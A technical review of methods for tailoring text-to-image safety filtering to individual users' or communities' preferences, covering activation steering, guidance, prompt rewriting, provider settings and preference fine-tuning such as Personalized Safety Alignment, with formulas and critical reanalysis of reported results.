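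The researchers had a language model write 2,300 pairs of similar prompts across six fixed categories of harm, such as a spiderweb tattoo with and without a swastika. They used the pairs to train a small network to turn the internal activity typical of an unsafe prompt into that of its safe partner. On prompts written to be unsafe, the share of images that ShieldGemma 2 flagged fell from 33.9% to 7.0% with the diffusion model Z-Image and from 31.7% to 4.8% with the autoregressive model Infinity. Steering a model's internal activity can therefore work on generators that have no denoising steps to adjust.

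The gate that gives the method its name helped less than one might expect. Z-Image did best without it, and Infinity did best with a simpler gate from earlier research. Oddly, ShieldGemma 2 passed two-thirds of the unmodified images. It has no rule against stereotypes, so it may have missed some of the hate and humiliation both before and after steering.

To serve different users, a developer could train one such network per category of content and switch on those that match each user's profile. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the network only on sexual content, the flagged share fell from 41.5% to 4.7% on Z-Image, and pictures for ordinary prompts still matched their captions almost as well as before. On Infinity, the same training cut the flagged share to 9.8%, but pictures for ordinary prompts matched their captions far less well. Nobody has tested several of these networks together.

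The nearest thing to a profile is in Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*. Their system takes a blacklist in words and a second list of things the generator may show. At each step, it estimates what the finished picture will look like and has CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures match texts, compare that estimate with both lists:

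$$H = \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{x \cdot b_m/\tau}\Big) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{x \cdot a_n/\tau}\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $b_m$ are the $M$ banned phrases, $a_n$ are the $N$ allowed ones, and $\tau$ is a constant from CLIP's training. The exponentials give the most weight to the best match in each list. If $H$ is above zero, the picture looks more like something banned than like anything allowed, and the program changes it in the direction that lowers $H$. In another version, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about the estimated picture.

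On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP version reduced the share of Ring-A-Bell prompts that produced nudity from 74.7% to 10.1%, and the vision-language version reduced it to 1.3%. The time per picture rose from 4.0 seconds to 6.7 with the CLIP version and 10.3 with the vision-language version. Quality on everyday prompts hardly changed. On Stable Diffusion 3, however, the FID almost doubled, from 29.0 to 56.3, which Tan and colleagues describe as slight degradation.

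They also ran a test close to a profile swap, blacklisting each of ten celebrities in turn and generating pictures of all ten. The blocked person became hard to recognise, while the other nine remained recognisable. The system also worked with up to nine people blocked at once. The choice of target therefore clearly affected the output, although the researchers had picked people whom CLIP recognises well and used another version of CLIP to judge the pictures.

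Blocking Tom Cruise while allowing Will Smith is easier than blocking gore while allowing surgery, because gore and surgery overlap. The allowed list in the experiments always contained the same hundred everyday categories, such as "apple" and "bed", and did not reflect anyone's wishes. Adding "surgical diagram" to the list might protect such pictures, but this has not been tested.

### What a connection to a profile would require

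All these researchers judged success by fixed standards, mostly nudity detectors and general safety classifiers. To follow a user's profile, a system would first have to convert it into the form each method uses to define unwanted content. For some methods this means writing a few words, and for others more training, though not of the generator itself.

| Method | What defines unwanted content | What a new perspective would need |
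|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | A description | A new description |
| SP-Guard | A list of concepts | A new list |
| Modular Energy Steering | Two lists or a question | New lists or a new question |
| Introspective Attention Modulation | A classifier trained on labelled examples | New examples and training |
| Conditioned Activation Transport | A network trained on pairs of prompts | New pairs and training |
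| Han and Lee's controller | A score from two fixed detectors | A new score and training |

The tests would also have to change. To check for side effects, the researchers mostly used captions of everyday photographs, which almost any user would allow. These tests can show that a method leaves a picture of a kitchen unchanged, but not that it keeps the wounds on the historian's soldiers while blocking nudity. Only the celebrity experiment included content that resembled the target but that the method was supposed to preserve.

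### Rewriting the prompt

A system can also leave the denoising alone and change the request. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, have a language model propose new versions of a risky prompt. The program gives each version $c'$ of the original prompt $c$ a penalty and keeps the one with the lowest:

$$J = d(c, c') + \alpha \max\big(0,\; \hat{u}(c') - \tau\big)$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the meaning has moved, $\hat{u}$ is the language model's estimate of how unsafe the new prompt is, $\tau$ is the risk the operator will tolerate, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of safety. The generator then makes a picture from the selected prompt, and a vision-language model checks it against the same $\tau$. If the picture fails, the process repeats, up to a fixed number of attempts.

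A hypothetical example for the surgeon prompt shows how $\tau$ affects the choice. A version with a bandage has a distance of 0.3 and a risk of 0.10, while a hospital garden has a distance of 1.1 and a risk of 0.01. With $\alpha$ at 20 and $\tau$ at 0.05, the bandage version scores 0.3 + 20 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 1.3, so the garden is chosen with a lower score of 1.1. With $\tau$ at 0.10, the bandage version scores 0.3 and is chosen instead. A setting that is too strict can therefore remove the surgeon as well as the blood.

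On three sets of risky prompts, SPOT reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's Inappropriate Probability from 0.36–0.52 to 0.04–0.06. For 3.6% of prompts, no attempt passed the check, and the system returned the last picture anyway. A user with strict limits would probably prefer a refusal.

Lee and colleagues also prove that some change is unavoidable. If 60% of the pictures for a prompt are unsafe and the target is 5%, at least 55% of the generator's output for that prompt has to change. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe" that scores each picture from 0 to 1. For a user who allows gore, a gory picture would score 0, so gore would not be a reason to rewrite the prompt.

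SPOT's own definition is far from that user's. The instruction to the rewriter demands a bright, cheerful scene "suitable even for very young children" and puts this above keeping the original atmosphere. The checker has to reject anything that would not suit a toddler's picture book, including conflict and suffering. Raising $\tau$ relaxes the standard without changing its subject. In Lee and colleagues' examples, sexual and violent elements both become stronger as $\tau$ goes up, so $\tau$ is another strength dial. The perspective is in the instructions, where it would be easy to change:

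| Part of the instructions | SPOT | The historian | A medical educator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to replace | Nudity, blood, weapons used against people, hate, self-harm, horror | Nudity and sexual content | Gore and nudity without a medical purpose |
| Mood | Cheerful, for very young children | As in the prompt | As in the prompt |
| What to keep | Main subjects, number of people, camera angle, background, style | The same, plus wounds and weapons | The same, plus anatomical detail |
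| What the checker passes | Pictures fit for toddlers | Pictures without nudity | Medical pictures and harmless ones |
| If the checker is unsure | Reject | The user decides | The user decides |

The rewriter's and the checker's instructions have to change together. If only the rewriter's instructions included the historian's preferences, the rewriter would leave the wounds in and the checker would reject them. The checker also might not follow new instructions, since Song and colleagues found that vision-language models often gave the same answer under different policies.

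SPOT made no changes to 97.7% of 3,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Lee and colleagues present this as evidence that SPOT is selective, but the checker's instructions name COCO-style pictures as an example of what is safe. The result is therefore weak evidence of how SPOT handles pictures that are fine for adults but unsuitable for toddlers, where a profile would matter.

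### What providers let developers set

Google lets developers set the strength of the safety filter for Imagen, its dedicated image generator. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes the setting as an optional value in each request, with the strictest value filtering out the most images. A single level applies to a list of harms that includes violent, sexual, derogatory and toxic content, according to *imagen safety settings* from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. The historian and the art teacher would have the same trouble with this setting as with the presets. It also can only withhold images, because it controls a filter.

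A second Imagen setting controls whether pictures may contain people, faces and children, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. Firebase lists all Imagen models as deprecated, with a shutdown as early as June 2026, and refers developers to the Gemini image models.

For Gemini, developers can set a threshold for each category of harmful content. An example in Firebase's *Understand and use safety settings* blocks harassment only at high risk but blocks hate speech at medium risk or above. It is unclear from the example whether these thresholds also apply to images Gemini generates. If they did, and if violence and sexual content had separate thresholds, a developer could let the historian generate images of wounds while still blocking nudity.

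OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 describes checks that apply OpenAI's own policy, not a user's.

| Setting | What it expresses |
|---|---|
| Imagen's filter level | Strength, for several harms together |
| Imagen's setting for people | A category |
| Gemini's thresholds | Strength, separately for each category |
| Presets in Diffusers | Strength |
| Editable text in Diffusers | Categories, in the developer's own words |

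None of these settings can represent a person's whole perspective. The medical educator's rule depends on the purpose of a picture, and the Ghanaian participant's objection to waving with the left hand doesn't fit any of the harms that Google names. A developer could type "waving with the left hand" into the text in Diffusers, but the method would work only if the generator could distinguish left from right.

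## Training a generator on a community's or a user's preferences

Guidance and prompt rewriting work with what a generator has already learned. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on examples of what people prefer.

Developers can train a separate model for each community or a single model that receives a user's profile with every request. With a separate model, every user gets the community's preferences and nobody needs a profile. A single model can treat users differently only if its training data includes the same prompt with different right answers for different people.

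### A model for Montréal's public spaces

In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal for two years to adapt Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to pictures of streets, parks and squares. Workshop participants came up with 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive and reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

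"Safety" here means that the place shown looks free from crime, hazards and harassment, for example because it has good lighting or clear visibility. It does not refer to whether the picture could harm a viewer. The project is still relevant to safety preferences because it shows what happens when a single model learns from people who disagree.

Eighteen participants compared pairs of generated images on up to three randomly chosen criteria per pair, moving a slider towards the image they thought was better. The dataset has 37,710 comparisons, 35,510 for training and 2,200 for testing.

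The researchers fine-tuned SDXL with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected examples. DPO needs one winner per pair, so they took a majority vote across the criteria. If a participant finds the square on the left more comfortable and more inviting but would feel safer in the one on the right, the left image wins by two votes to one, and training pushes the model towards the square that the participant considers less safe.

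In the test, participants preferred the fine-tuned model's image about 700 times and the original model's about 300 times, so the fine-tuned model won 70% of the comparisons that had a winner. In some 1,100 other comparisons, about half the total, participants were neutral. Fine-tuning helped most with comfort and invitingness, which had the most training data. The fine-tuned model's images had clearer walkways and more seating, but did not reliably include ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

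A later account of the project, *The urban right to AI* (2026), interprets neutral answers as indifference, ambiguity or an unresolved trade-off. More training data might help if the differences between the images were too subtle, but not if people wanted incompatible things. Participants with mobility challenges typically gave lower scores for accessibility or safety, which is a sign of such differences. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that future systems could add personalised layers to a shared model. Eighteen participants also cannot represent a city of about two million.

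### Defaults for Qatar and the Arab world

The Qatar Computing Research Institute developed Oryx-IG, an image generator for Qatari, Arabic and Islamic contexts. Its developers' paper, *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes knowledge, which determines whether the model can draw the Museum of Islamic Art in Doha, from preference, which determines what it draws when the prompt leaves something open, such as whether a woman wears a hijab. The picture of Saraswati with a guitar that a PLACES participant submitted was probably a failure of knowledge.

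The team wrote more than 23,000 search terms covering landmarks, clothing, ceremonies and daily life, and collected over two million images from Google Images and Flickr. They removed blurred, irrelevant, watermarked, sexual and violent pictures, which left about 480,000 images with captions. They then fine-tuned FLUX.1-schnell using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

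The Oryx-IG paper mentions DPO in its summary but describes training only on images and captions. If that description is complete, Oryx-IG's defaults come from the images the team chose to collect, and no one in the community chose between pairs of images.

The fine-tuned model is also only one part of the product, which translates Arabic prompts into English, rewrites them to add culturally appropriate constraints, and checks both the prompt and the finished image. Modest clothing in a picture may therefore come from the fine-tuning or the rewritten prompt.

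To evaluate the model, the team generated images for 1,000 prompts and had Google's Gemini score them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Cultural compliance | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, before fine-tuning | 78.9 | 72.7 | 78.3 |
| Oryx-IG | 85.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 85.2 | 96.9 | 92.6 |

Fine-tuning raised cultural compliance by 6.6 points, but ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, did almost as well. One reason may be that many of the prompts name the culture, as in "Two Qatari men in a traditional majlis", so a model can score fairly well by following instructions closely. Using only prompts that don't specify a culture would better test the models' defaults. The scores also depend on how Gemini applies Arab and Islamic norms, and Abbas and colleagues do not report asking people in Qatar to score the same images.

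Like the Montréal model, Oryx-IG has one set of defaults for all its users. Someone in Doha who wants a different style of dress has to ask for it in every prompt.

### Learning one person's taste

Some researchers have trained models on the preferences of real individuals, but these preferences concern how attractive a picture is. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 aesthetic ratings of 5,077 generated images for *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. They removed harmful images before anyone rated them, so the data contain no safety preferences.

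The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much someone will like an image. The model takes in the image, the prompt, the user's demographic attributes and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user. During training, the program adjusts each person's embedding to fit that person's ratings. A new user rates 15 images, and the system blends the embeddings of the five people in the training data whose tastes are most similar to theirs.

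Maerten and colleagues' model was right 66.3% of the time about which of two images a new user had rated higher, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a reward model that gives an image the same score for every user. The researchers also tested pairs on which users disagreed, where a model like HPSv3 can do no better than 50%. On these pairs, their model was right 61.4% of the time for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users, so it learned only a little about a new user's taste from fifteen ratings.

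The researchers did not change the generator's weights. A language model wrote 20 versions of a prompt, the generator, FLUX.2, made an image from each, and the reward model selected the best one. They repeated this for up to five rounds. Six people represented in the training data then chose between images made from the same prompt, without knowing how each had been made. The researchers converted their 7,650 comparisons into Elo ratings.

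| Image optimised for | Score |
|---|---|
| The participant's own taste | 1065 |
| Another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Nobody (original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPSv3's general score | 959 |

The comparison with another participant's images is a profile-swap test with real people. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 27 points means participants would choose the image made for them over one made for somebody else about 54% of the time. Images optimised for a participant's own taste scored 49 points above those from the original prompt, and images optimised for another person's taste scored 22 points above, so nearly half of the improvement was not specific to the participant. A method that learns safety preferences could likewise gain partly by becoming stricter for everybody.

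Other researchers build individual users' preferences into the generator itself. *Personalized Preference Fine tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) trains one generator for many users and obtains each user's embedding from a vision-language model. According to the paper's supplement, four examples per user are enough to build an embedding. *Premier* learns an embedding for each user during training and represents a new user as a mixture of existing users, while *PIPE* describes every user as a weighted mixture of a few basic user types.

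*PIPE* reports that its images beat those of unmodified SDXL 66.2% of the time, but without a swap test it is unclear how many of those wins came from personalisation. Progress is also hard to measure during training. The supplement to the 2025 method says that no automatic metric exists for individual preference, so its developers chose a key setting using PickScore, which predicts general appeal.

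### A thousand simulated users

Lei and colleagues apply this kind of training to safety in a method called Personalized Safety Alignment (PSA). They found no public dataset that linked detailed user profiles to preferences about generated images. Real profiles would also have raised privacy concerns, since they include health and religion. The researchers therefore simulated the users and built a dataset called Sage in four steps:

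1. They combined attributes such as age, gender, religion, and physical and mental health into 1,000 profiles.
2. GPT-4.1-mini inferred what each simulated user would want to ban and what the user would tolerate.
3. For each harmful concept, such as racist graffiti, the same model wrote prompts that depict it explicitly. It then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful element while keeping the layout and style of the scene.
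4. The generator FLUX.1-dev drew both versions, giving a pair of similar images, one unsafe and one safe.

Sage contains 44,100 prompts about 810 concepts in ten categories. PSA applies users' preferences to seven subjective categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda) but not to the other three.

The profiles fall into five clusters, from tolerant to as restrictive as possible. In the evaluation, a 35-year-old man with a hearing impairment represents the most permissive setting, and a five-year-old girl with an intellectual disability represents the strictest. A 60-year-old Christian woman with depression, who bans self-harm and sexual content, falls between them.

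The pairs are good but not perfect. In the researchers' check, a vision-language model found harmful content in 90.8% of the images FLUX.1-dev generated from 500 unsafe prompts. By that measure, nearly one in ten "unsafe" images showed nothing harmful, so their pairs gave the generator little to learn from.

### Which image each user is assumed to prefer

To train the generator, Lei and colleagues need to know which image in each pair a given user prefers. They work this out with a rule. Let $x^s$ be the safe image and $x^h$ the harmful one. The preferred image $x^+$ is

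$$x^+ = \begin{cases} x^s & \text{if the prompt is the safe version} \\ x^s & \text{if the prompt is harmful and the user bans the concept} \\ x^h & \text{if the prompt is harmful and the user tolerates the concept} \end{cases}$$

The other image in the pair is the rejected one, $x^-$.

Suppose Ana bans violence and Ben tolerates it. The harmful prompt is "a soldier stabbing an enemy in a muddy trench", and the safe version is "a soldier handing a comrade a water bottle in a muddy trench".

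| Prompt | User | Preferred image | Rejected image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing | Ana | Water bottle | Stabbing |
| Stabbing | Ben | Stabbing | Water bottle |
| Water bottle | Ana | Water bottle | Stabbing |
| Water bottle | Ben | Water bottle | Stabbing |

The generator learns to use the profile only from the prompt about the stabbing. Ana and Ben send the same words and the images are the same, so the right answer depends entirely on who is asking. The profile makes no difference for the water bottle prompt.

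The safe image is preferred in three of the four rows. The generator should learn that two of these apply only to harmless prompts, but training on them could also affect its output for harmful ones. This may be one reason Inappropriate Probability fell even under PSA's most permissive profile, though nobody has tested it.

The rule also simplifies what people want. It can't represent someone who accepts a bruise but not a stabbing, and it makes no exception for medical purposes. It treats anyone who tolerates violence as preferring a violent image whenever the prompt includes violence. That suits a historian who requested a battle scene, but perhaps not a user who has no preference between a violent image and a nonviolent one.

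### From pairs of images to a training objective

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which Maerten and colleagues also used to calculate their scores. It assumes that each image has a reward $r$ for a given prompt $p$, and that people usually choose the image with the higher one:

$$P(x^+ \text{ beats } x^-) = \sigma\big(r(x^+, p) - r(x^-, p)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

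Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a larger difference moves it towards 1.

Developers want the generator to produce images with high rewards without drifting too far from its original version, the reference model. If $\pi_\theta(x \mid p)$ is the probability that the trained model produces image $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same for the reference model, the best solution to this problem satisfies

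$$r(x, p) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid p)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against the model. Both images in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^+ \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+ \mid p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^- \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^- \mid p)}\right)$$

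The loss falls as the trained model raises the probability of the preferred image relative to the rejected one. Developers don't need to train a separate reward model, because the formula no longer contains the rewards.

A language model can calculate the probability of a text word by word, but a diffusion model has no practical way to calculate the probability of a finished picture. Diffusion-DPO, the version for such models, instead uses the model's error in predicting the noise added to each image. A smaller error indicates that the model considers the image more likely. Let $\ell_\theta(x, p)$ be the trained model's squared error and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x, p)$ the reference model's. Then

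$$\Delta = \big[\ell_\theta(x^+, p) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+, p)\big] - \big[\ell_\theta(x^-, p) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-, p)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, T\, \omega(\lambda_t)\, \Delta\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of noise steps, and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight that depends on how noisy the image is at step $t$. $\beta$ has a minus sign because a lower error means a higher probability. An early version of the PSA paper prints the rejected image in both reference terms, which would make them cancel out. This is almost certainly a typo, since the reference is needed to limit the drift.

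Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.30 on both images. After some training, the new model's error is 0.28 on the preferred image and 0.31 on the rejected one. Then $\Delta$ is −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03. If the factors in front of $\Delta$ multiply to 50, the loss is $-\log \sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.20. Before training, $\Delta$ was zero and the loss was 0.69.

The loss depends only on the difference between the model's errors on the two images. If the errors had risen to 0.31 on the preferred image and 0.34 on the rejected one, $\Delta$ would still be −0.03 and the loss still 0.20, even though the model had become worse at drawing both. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee good pictures, and developers have to check quality separately.

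The last step makes the error depend on the user. PSA takes its loss from *Personalized Preference Fine tuning of Diffusion Models*, which gives the model a user embedding $u$ along with the prompt:

$$\Delta_u = \big[\ell_\theta(x^+, p, u) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+, p, u)\big] - \big[\ell_\theta(x^-, p, u) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-, p, u)\big]$$

Ana and Ben show why this helps. For the prompt about the stabbing, their preferred and rejected images are reversed. If the generator ignores $u$, any $\Delta$ that it achieves for Ana has the opposite sign for Ben. Let $z$ be the number inside $\sigma$ for Ana, so that it is $-z$ for Ben. Their average loss is

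$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log \sigma(z) - \log \sigma(-z)\big]$$

This is smallest at $z = 0$, where it equals 0.69, the loss before training. A generator that doesn't use the profile therefore cannot reduce its loss on such a pair of users, while one that does can bring both losses close to zero. If more users resembled Ana than Ben, a generator that didn't use the profile could still reduce its loss somewhat by fitting the majority's preferences.

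### How the profile enters the generator

The generator needs the profile as numbers. A language model first condenses the user's attributes and lists of banned and allowed content into one or two sentences. A second language model, Qwen2.5-7B, processes these sentences, and a program averages that model's internal activity across the words and scales the result to a standard length to produce an embedding. Lei and colleagues state that the activity comes from the final hidden layer, which they identify as layer 32, and that the embedding has 4,096 numbers. At four bytes per number, each user's embedding would take up 16 KB.

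An adapter, a small set of added weights, connects the embedding to the generator's cross-attention layers, which normally link the picture only to the prompt:

$$A_{\text{text}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Z W_q (e W_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) e W_v$$

Here $Z$ represents the regions of the picture, $e$ represents the words of the prompt, and the $W$ matrices are learned weights. The product of $ZW_q$ and $eW_k$ measures how well each region matches each word. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a suitable range. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and each region receives a mixture of the word information $eW_v$ in those proportions.

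PSA adds a second branch, which does the same with the user embedding, and adds the two results together:

$$A_{\text{user}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Z W_q (u W'_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) u W'_v, \qquad Z' = A_{\text{text}} + A_{\text{user}}$$

Training keeps the text branch's weights fixed and adjusts the new matrices $W'_k$ and $W'_v$ to adapt the picture to a profile. An early version of the paper instead describes training all these weights together. Keeping the text branch fixed lets a developer recover the original generator by removing the user branch.

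The method may be limited if the embedding enters as a single vector, because each region then has only one item to attend to. Softmax gives that item a weight of 1, so the branch adds the same information to every region. Later layers can still turn this into local changes, such as removing a knife but keeping the trench. Splitting the embedding into several vectors would let different regions respond to different parts of the profile from the start.

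Keeping the profile out of the prompt may also prevent the people in the pictures from resembling the user, which happened when profiles were appended to prompts. In Lei and colleagues' tests, PSA followed the simulated profiles more often than prompt-based alternatives did.

PSA's computing requirements are low enough for ordinary use. Training took 5,000 steps on eight consumer graphics cards, which lasted about 6 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 42 hours for SDXL. The adapter adds about 6% to the time it takes to generate a picture. The embeddings of a million users would fit into 16 GB, and adding a user requires only a written profile, with no further training. By contrast, building a model like Oryx-IG for another community would require collecting new images and fine-tuning again.

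### What the human check of Sage covered

Three experts reviewed 300 image-text pairs from Sage, 30 from each of the ten categories. For each pair, they judged whether the unsafe image clearly showed the harmful concept and whether the rewritten prompt removed it while keeping the rest of the scene. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83 out of 1. Sage's automatic labels matched the experts' consensus well, with an F1 score of 91.3%.

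These questions are about what a picture contains. DIVE's raters instead judged how harmful a picture was, and their agreement was only 0.24. The two studies used different images and statistics, so the size of the gap means little. But people can easily agree that a picture shows a stabbing and still disagree about whether they want to see it.

The experts did not check whether real people hold the preferences that GPT-4.1-mini assigned to the simulated users. For example, they did not ask 60-year-old Christian women with depression whether they would ban sexual content. If a guess is wrong, the rule still turns it into a training label and the generator learns it. A test with the same simulated profiles would then count the mistake as a success. The risk is considerable, because demographic attributes did little to predict new people's ratings in the text datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues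 studied.

Wrong guesses would matter less if the generator relied mainly on the lists of banned and allowed content, since real users could write their own. But in Sage, GPT-4.1-mini inferred the lists from the simulated users' attributes. A combination it considered unlikely, such as a devout older woman who illustrates battlefield surgery, may be rare or absent in the training data, so the generator could respond to her age and religion and overlook her list. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated profiles may not capture how inconsistent real preferences are or how they change. Researchers could test the guesses directly by asking real people what they ban, having GPT-4.1-mini guess those bans from their attributes, and counting how often the two agree.

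## How far profile conditioning works

Lei and colleagues tested PSA, which feeds a user's profile into the generator through an adapter, in two experiments. In the first, they counted how often its images complied with a simulated user's bans and permissions, and compared the results with those of generators that received the profile in the prompt. In the second, they ran the same risky prompts under five profiles, from very permissive to very strict, and measured how much harmful content remained.

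### Putting the profile in the prompt instead

A developer could avoid training an adapter by adding the user's preferences to the prompt. Lei and colleagues tried this in three ways:

- **Profile:** they appended a description of the user, such as "for a 5-year-old user who is sensitive to violence".
- **Categories:** they appended lists of banned and allowed categories.
- **Rewriting:** GPT-4 rewrote the prompt to suit the user before the generator received it.

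They used each with the unmodified generator and with SafetyDPO, a generator fine-tuned on pairs of safe and unsafe images to apply one standard to everyone. They retrained SafetyDPO on Sage, so it learned from the same data as PSA. The table gives pass rates in percent. All users in it are simulated; "seen" users had profiles in the training data, and "unseen" users did not.

| Method | SD 1.5, seen | SD 1.5, unseen | SDXL, seen | SDXL, unseen |
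|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 22.1 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Unmodified + profile | 45.6 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Unmodified + categories | 49.4 | 47.1 | 49.9 | 47.6 |
| Unmodified + rewriting | 54.6 | 51.8 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| SafetyDPO + profile | 48.8 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| SafetyDPO + categories | 52.9 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 51.6 |
| SafetyDPO + rewriting | 56.4 | 53.3 | 57.2 | 54.4 |
| PSA | 64.3 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 65.2 |

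PSA beat the best alternative by about 11 points on SDXL and 8 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though nearly a third of its SDXL images still failed.

PSA does slightly worse for unseen users, but most of the drop is probably not due to memorised profiles. On SDXL, PSA lost 3.2 points, and SafetyDPO with rewriting lost 2.8 even though it was not trained on user profiles. The unseen users' cases were apparently a little harder for every method. But the same simulation produced all the users, so this test provides little evidence of how PSA would handle a real person.

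Lei and colleagues show how the alternatives fail, using a prompt that hints at self-harm by describing a defeated-looking young man standing waist-deep in a cold river at twilight. When they appended the user's profile to the prompt, the man began to look like the user. These generators treat the whole prompt as a description of the picture, so the words "5-year-old user" can put a child in it. When they appended the banned categories, most of the self-harm elements stayed, probably because the list still mentions the banned things and older generators handle negation poorly.

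Rewriting removed the self-harm for everyone, including the most permissive user. This may be partly because GPT-4 was instructed to sanitise the prompt according to the profile. Instructing it to leave allowed content alone would make a stronger baseline, but Lei and colleagues did not try this. They also illustrate all three failures with example pictures and do not report how often each occurs.

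### Stricter for everyone

In the second experiment, Lei and colleagues used five profiles, L1 to L5. The table shows Inappropriate Probability (IP) on Sage's test prompts. SLD is Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting, which they tested only on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Generator | What the profile bans | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 0.505 | 0.580 |
| SafetyDPO | – | 0.430 | 0.465 |
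| SLD | – | 0.311 | – |
| PSA, L1 | Non-consensual content | 0.256 | 0.390 |
| PSA, L2 | Self-harm, sexuality | 0.223 | 0.329 |
| PSA, L3 | Like L2, but tolerates some violence | 0.215 | 0.291 |
| PSA, L4 | Hate, propaganda, violence | 0.200 | 0.158 |
| PSA, L5 | All seven subjective categories | 0.203 | 0.096 |

The profile clearly affects the output on SDXL, where IP is four times as high under L1 as under L5. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the five profiles give similar results. Adapter size may be one reason. SDXL's adapter has 348 million parameters, or 12% of the model, while Stable Diffusion 1.5's has 22 million, or 2.5%.

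To separate general strictness from steering, we can ask how much of the fall in IP under the strictest profile also occurs under the most permissive one:

$$\text{shared part of the fall} = \frac{\text{IP}_{\text{unmodified}} - \text{IP}_{\text{L1}}}{\text{IP}_{\text{unmodified}} - \text{IP}_{\text{L5}}}$$

Lei and colleagues do not calculate this share themselves, but their figures allow it for Sage, for three other sets of risky prompts and for a second classifier:

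| Prompts and classifier | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Sage, usual classifiers | 82% | 39% |
| CoProV2, usual classifiers | 78% | 52% |
| I2P, usual classifiers | 79% | 49% |
| UD, usual classifiers | 81% | 45% |
| Sage, vision-language classifier | 90% | 71% |

The last row matters most. The usual IP score combines NudeNet with Q16, a general classifier of inappropriate images, and both have trouble with subjects such as propaganda. Lei and colleagues therefore also used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to check each image for Sage's ten categories. On 300 images of the more complex subjects, it reached an F1 score of 0.89 against human judgments, compared with 0.61 for NudeNet and Q16 together. By this measure, 84.2% of images from the unmodified SDXL contained something harmful, compared with 33.0% under L1 and 12.4% under L5. So even on SDXL, most of the reduction also occurred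 under L1, the profile of a user who had banned almost nothing.

L1's own bans explain some of the shared part, and one description of the user type that L1 represents adds explicit hate speech to those bans. But these bans could explain the whole fall from 84.2% to 33.0% only if they covered about 61% of the images that the classifier originally flagged. That seems unlikely, even though the three categories that PSA doesn't leave to users could account for some of the fall.

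The remaining difference between L1 and L5 could still come from something like a change in how strongly the generator suppresses unsafe content overall. Comparing L2 and L4 would be a good test, because the generator should remove nudity and keep violence under L2 and do the opposite under L4. Lei and colleagues report only the total for each profile, which cannot show whether it does.

L3 is described as at least as permissive as L2, so its total IP should be the same or higher, but it is lower on all four sets of prompts with both generators. The gap is small with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it is 0.038 on the Sage prompts with SDXL. The generators may have responded to something else in the profiles, since L2 is a 60-year-old woman and L3 is a 20-year-old man.

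### What a permissive user gets

A generator that is stricter for everyone is of little use to someone who allows violence. Even PSA's most permissive setting leaves less flagged content than SafetyDPO on both models, and less than SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Judging by these figures, a historian with the L1 profile who asks for a battle would lose more of what he asked for than with the uniform methods PSA was meant to improve on.

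Lei and colleagues read the permissive results more favourably, arguing that L1 relaxes over-cautious constraints and so restores the image quality that safety methods usually reduce. Their evidence comes from 10,000 captions of everyday photographs. HPS predicts which images people will prefer, the aesthetic score predicts how attractive an image is, and CLIPScore measures how well it matches the caption.

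| SDXL | HPS | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.284 | 5.90 | 36.04 |
| SafetyDPO | 0.261 | 5.37 | 36.13 |
| PSA, L1 | 0.302 | 6.05 | 36.36 |
| PSA, L5 | 0.287 | 5.51 | 34.30 |

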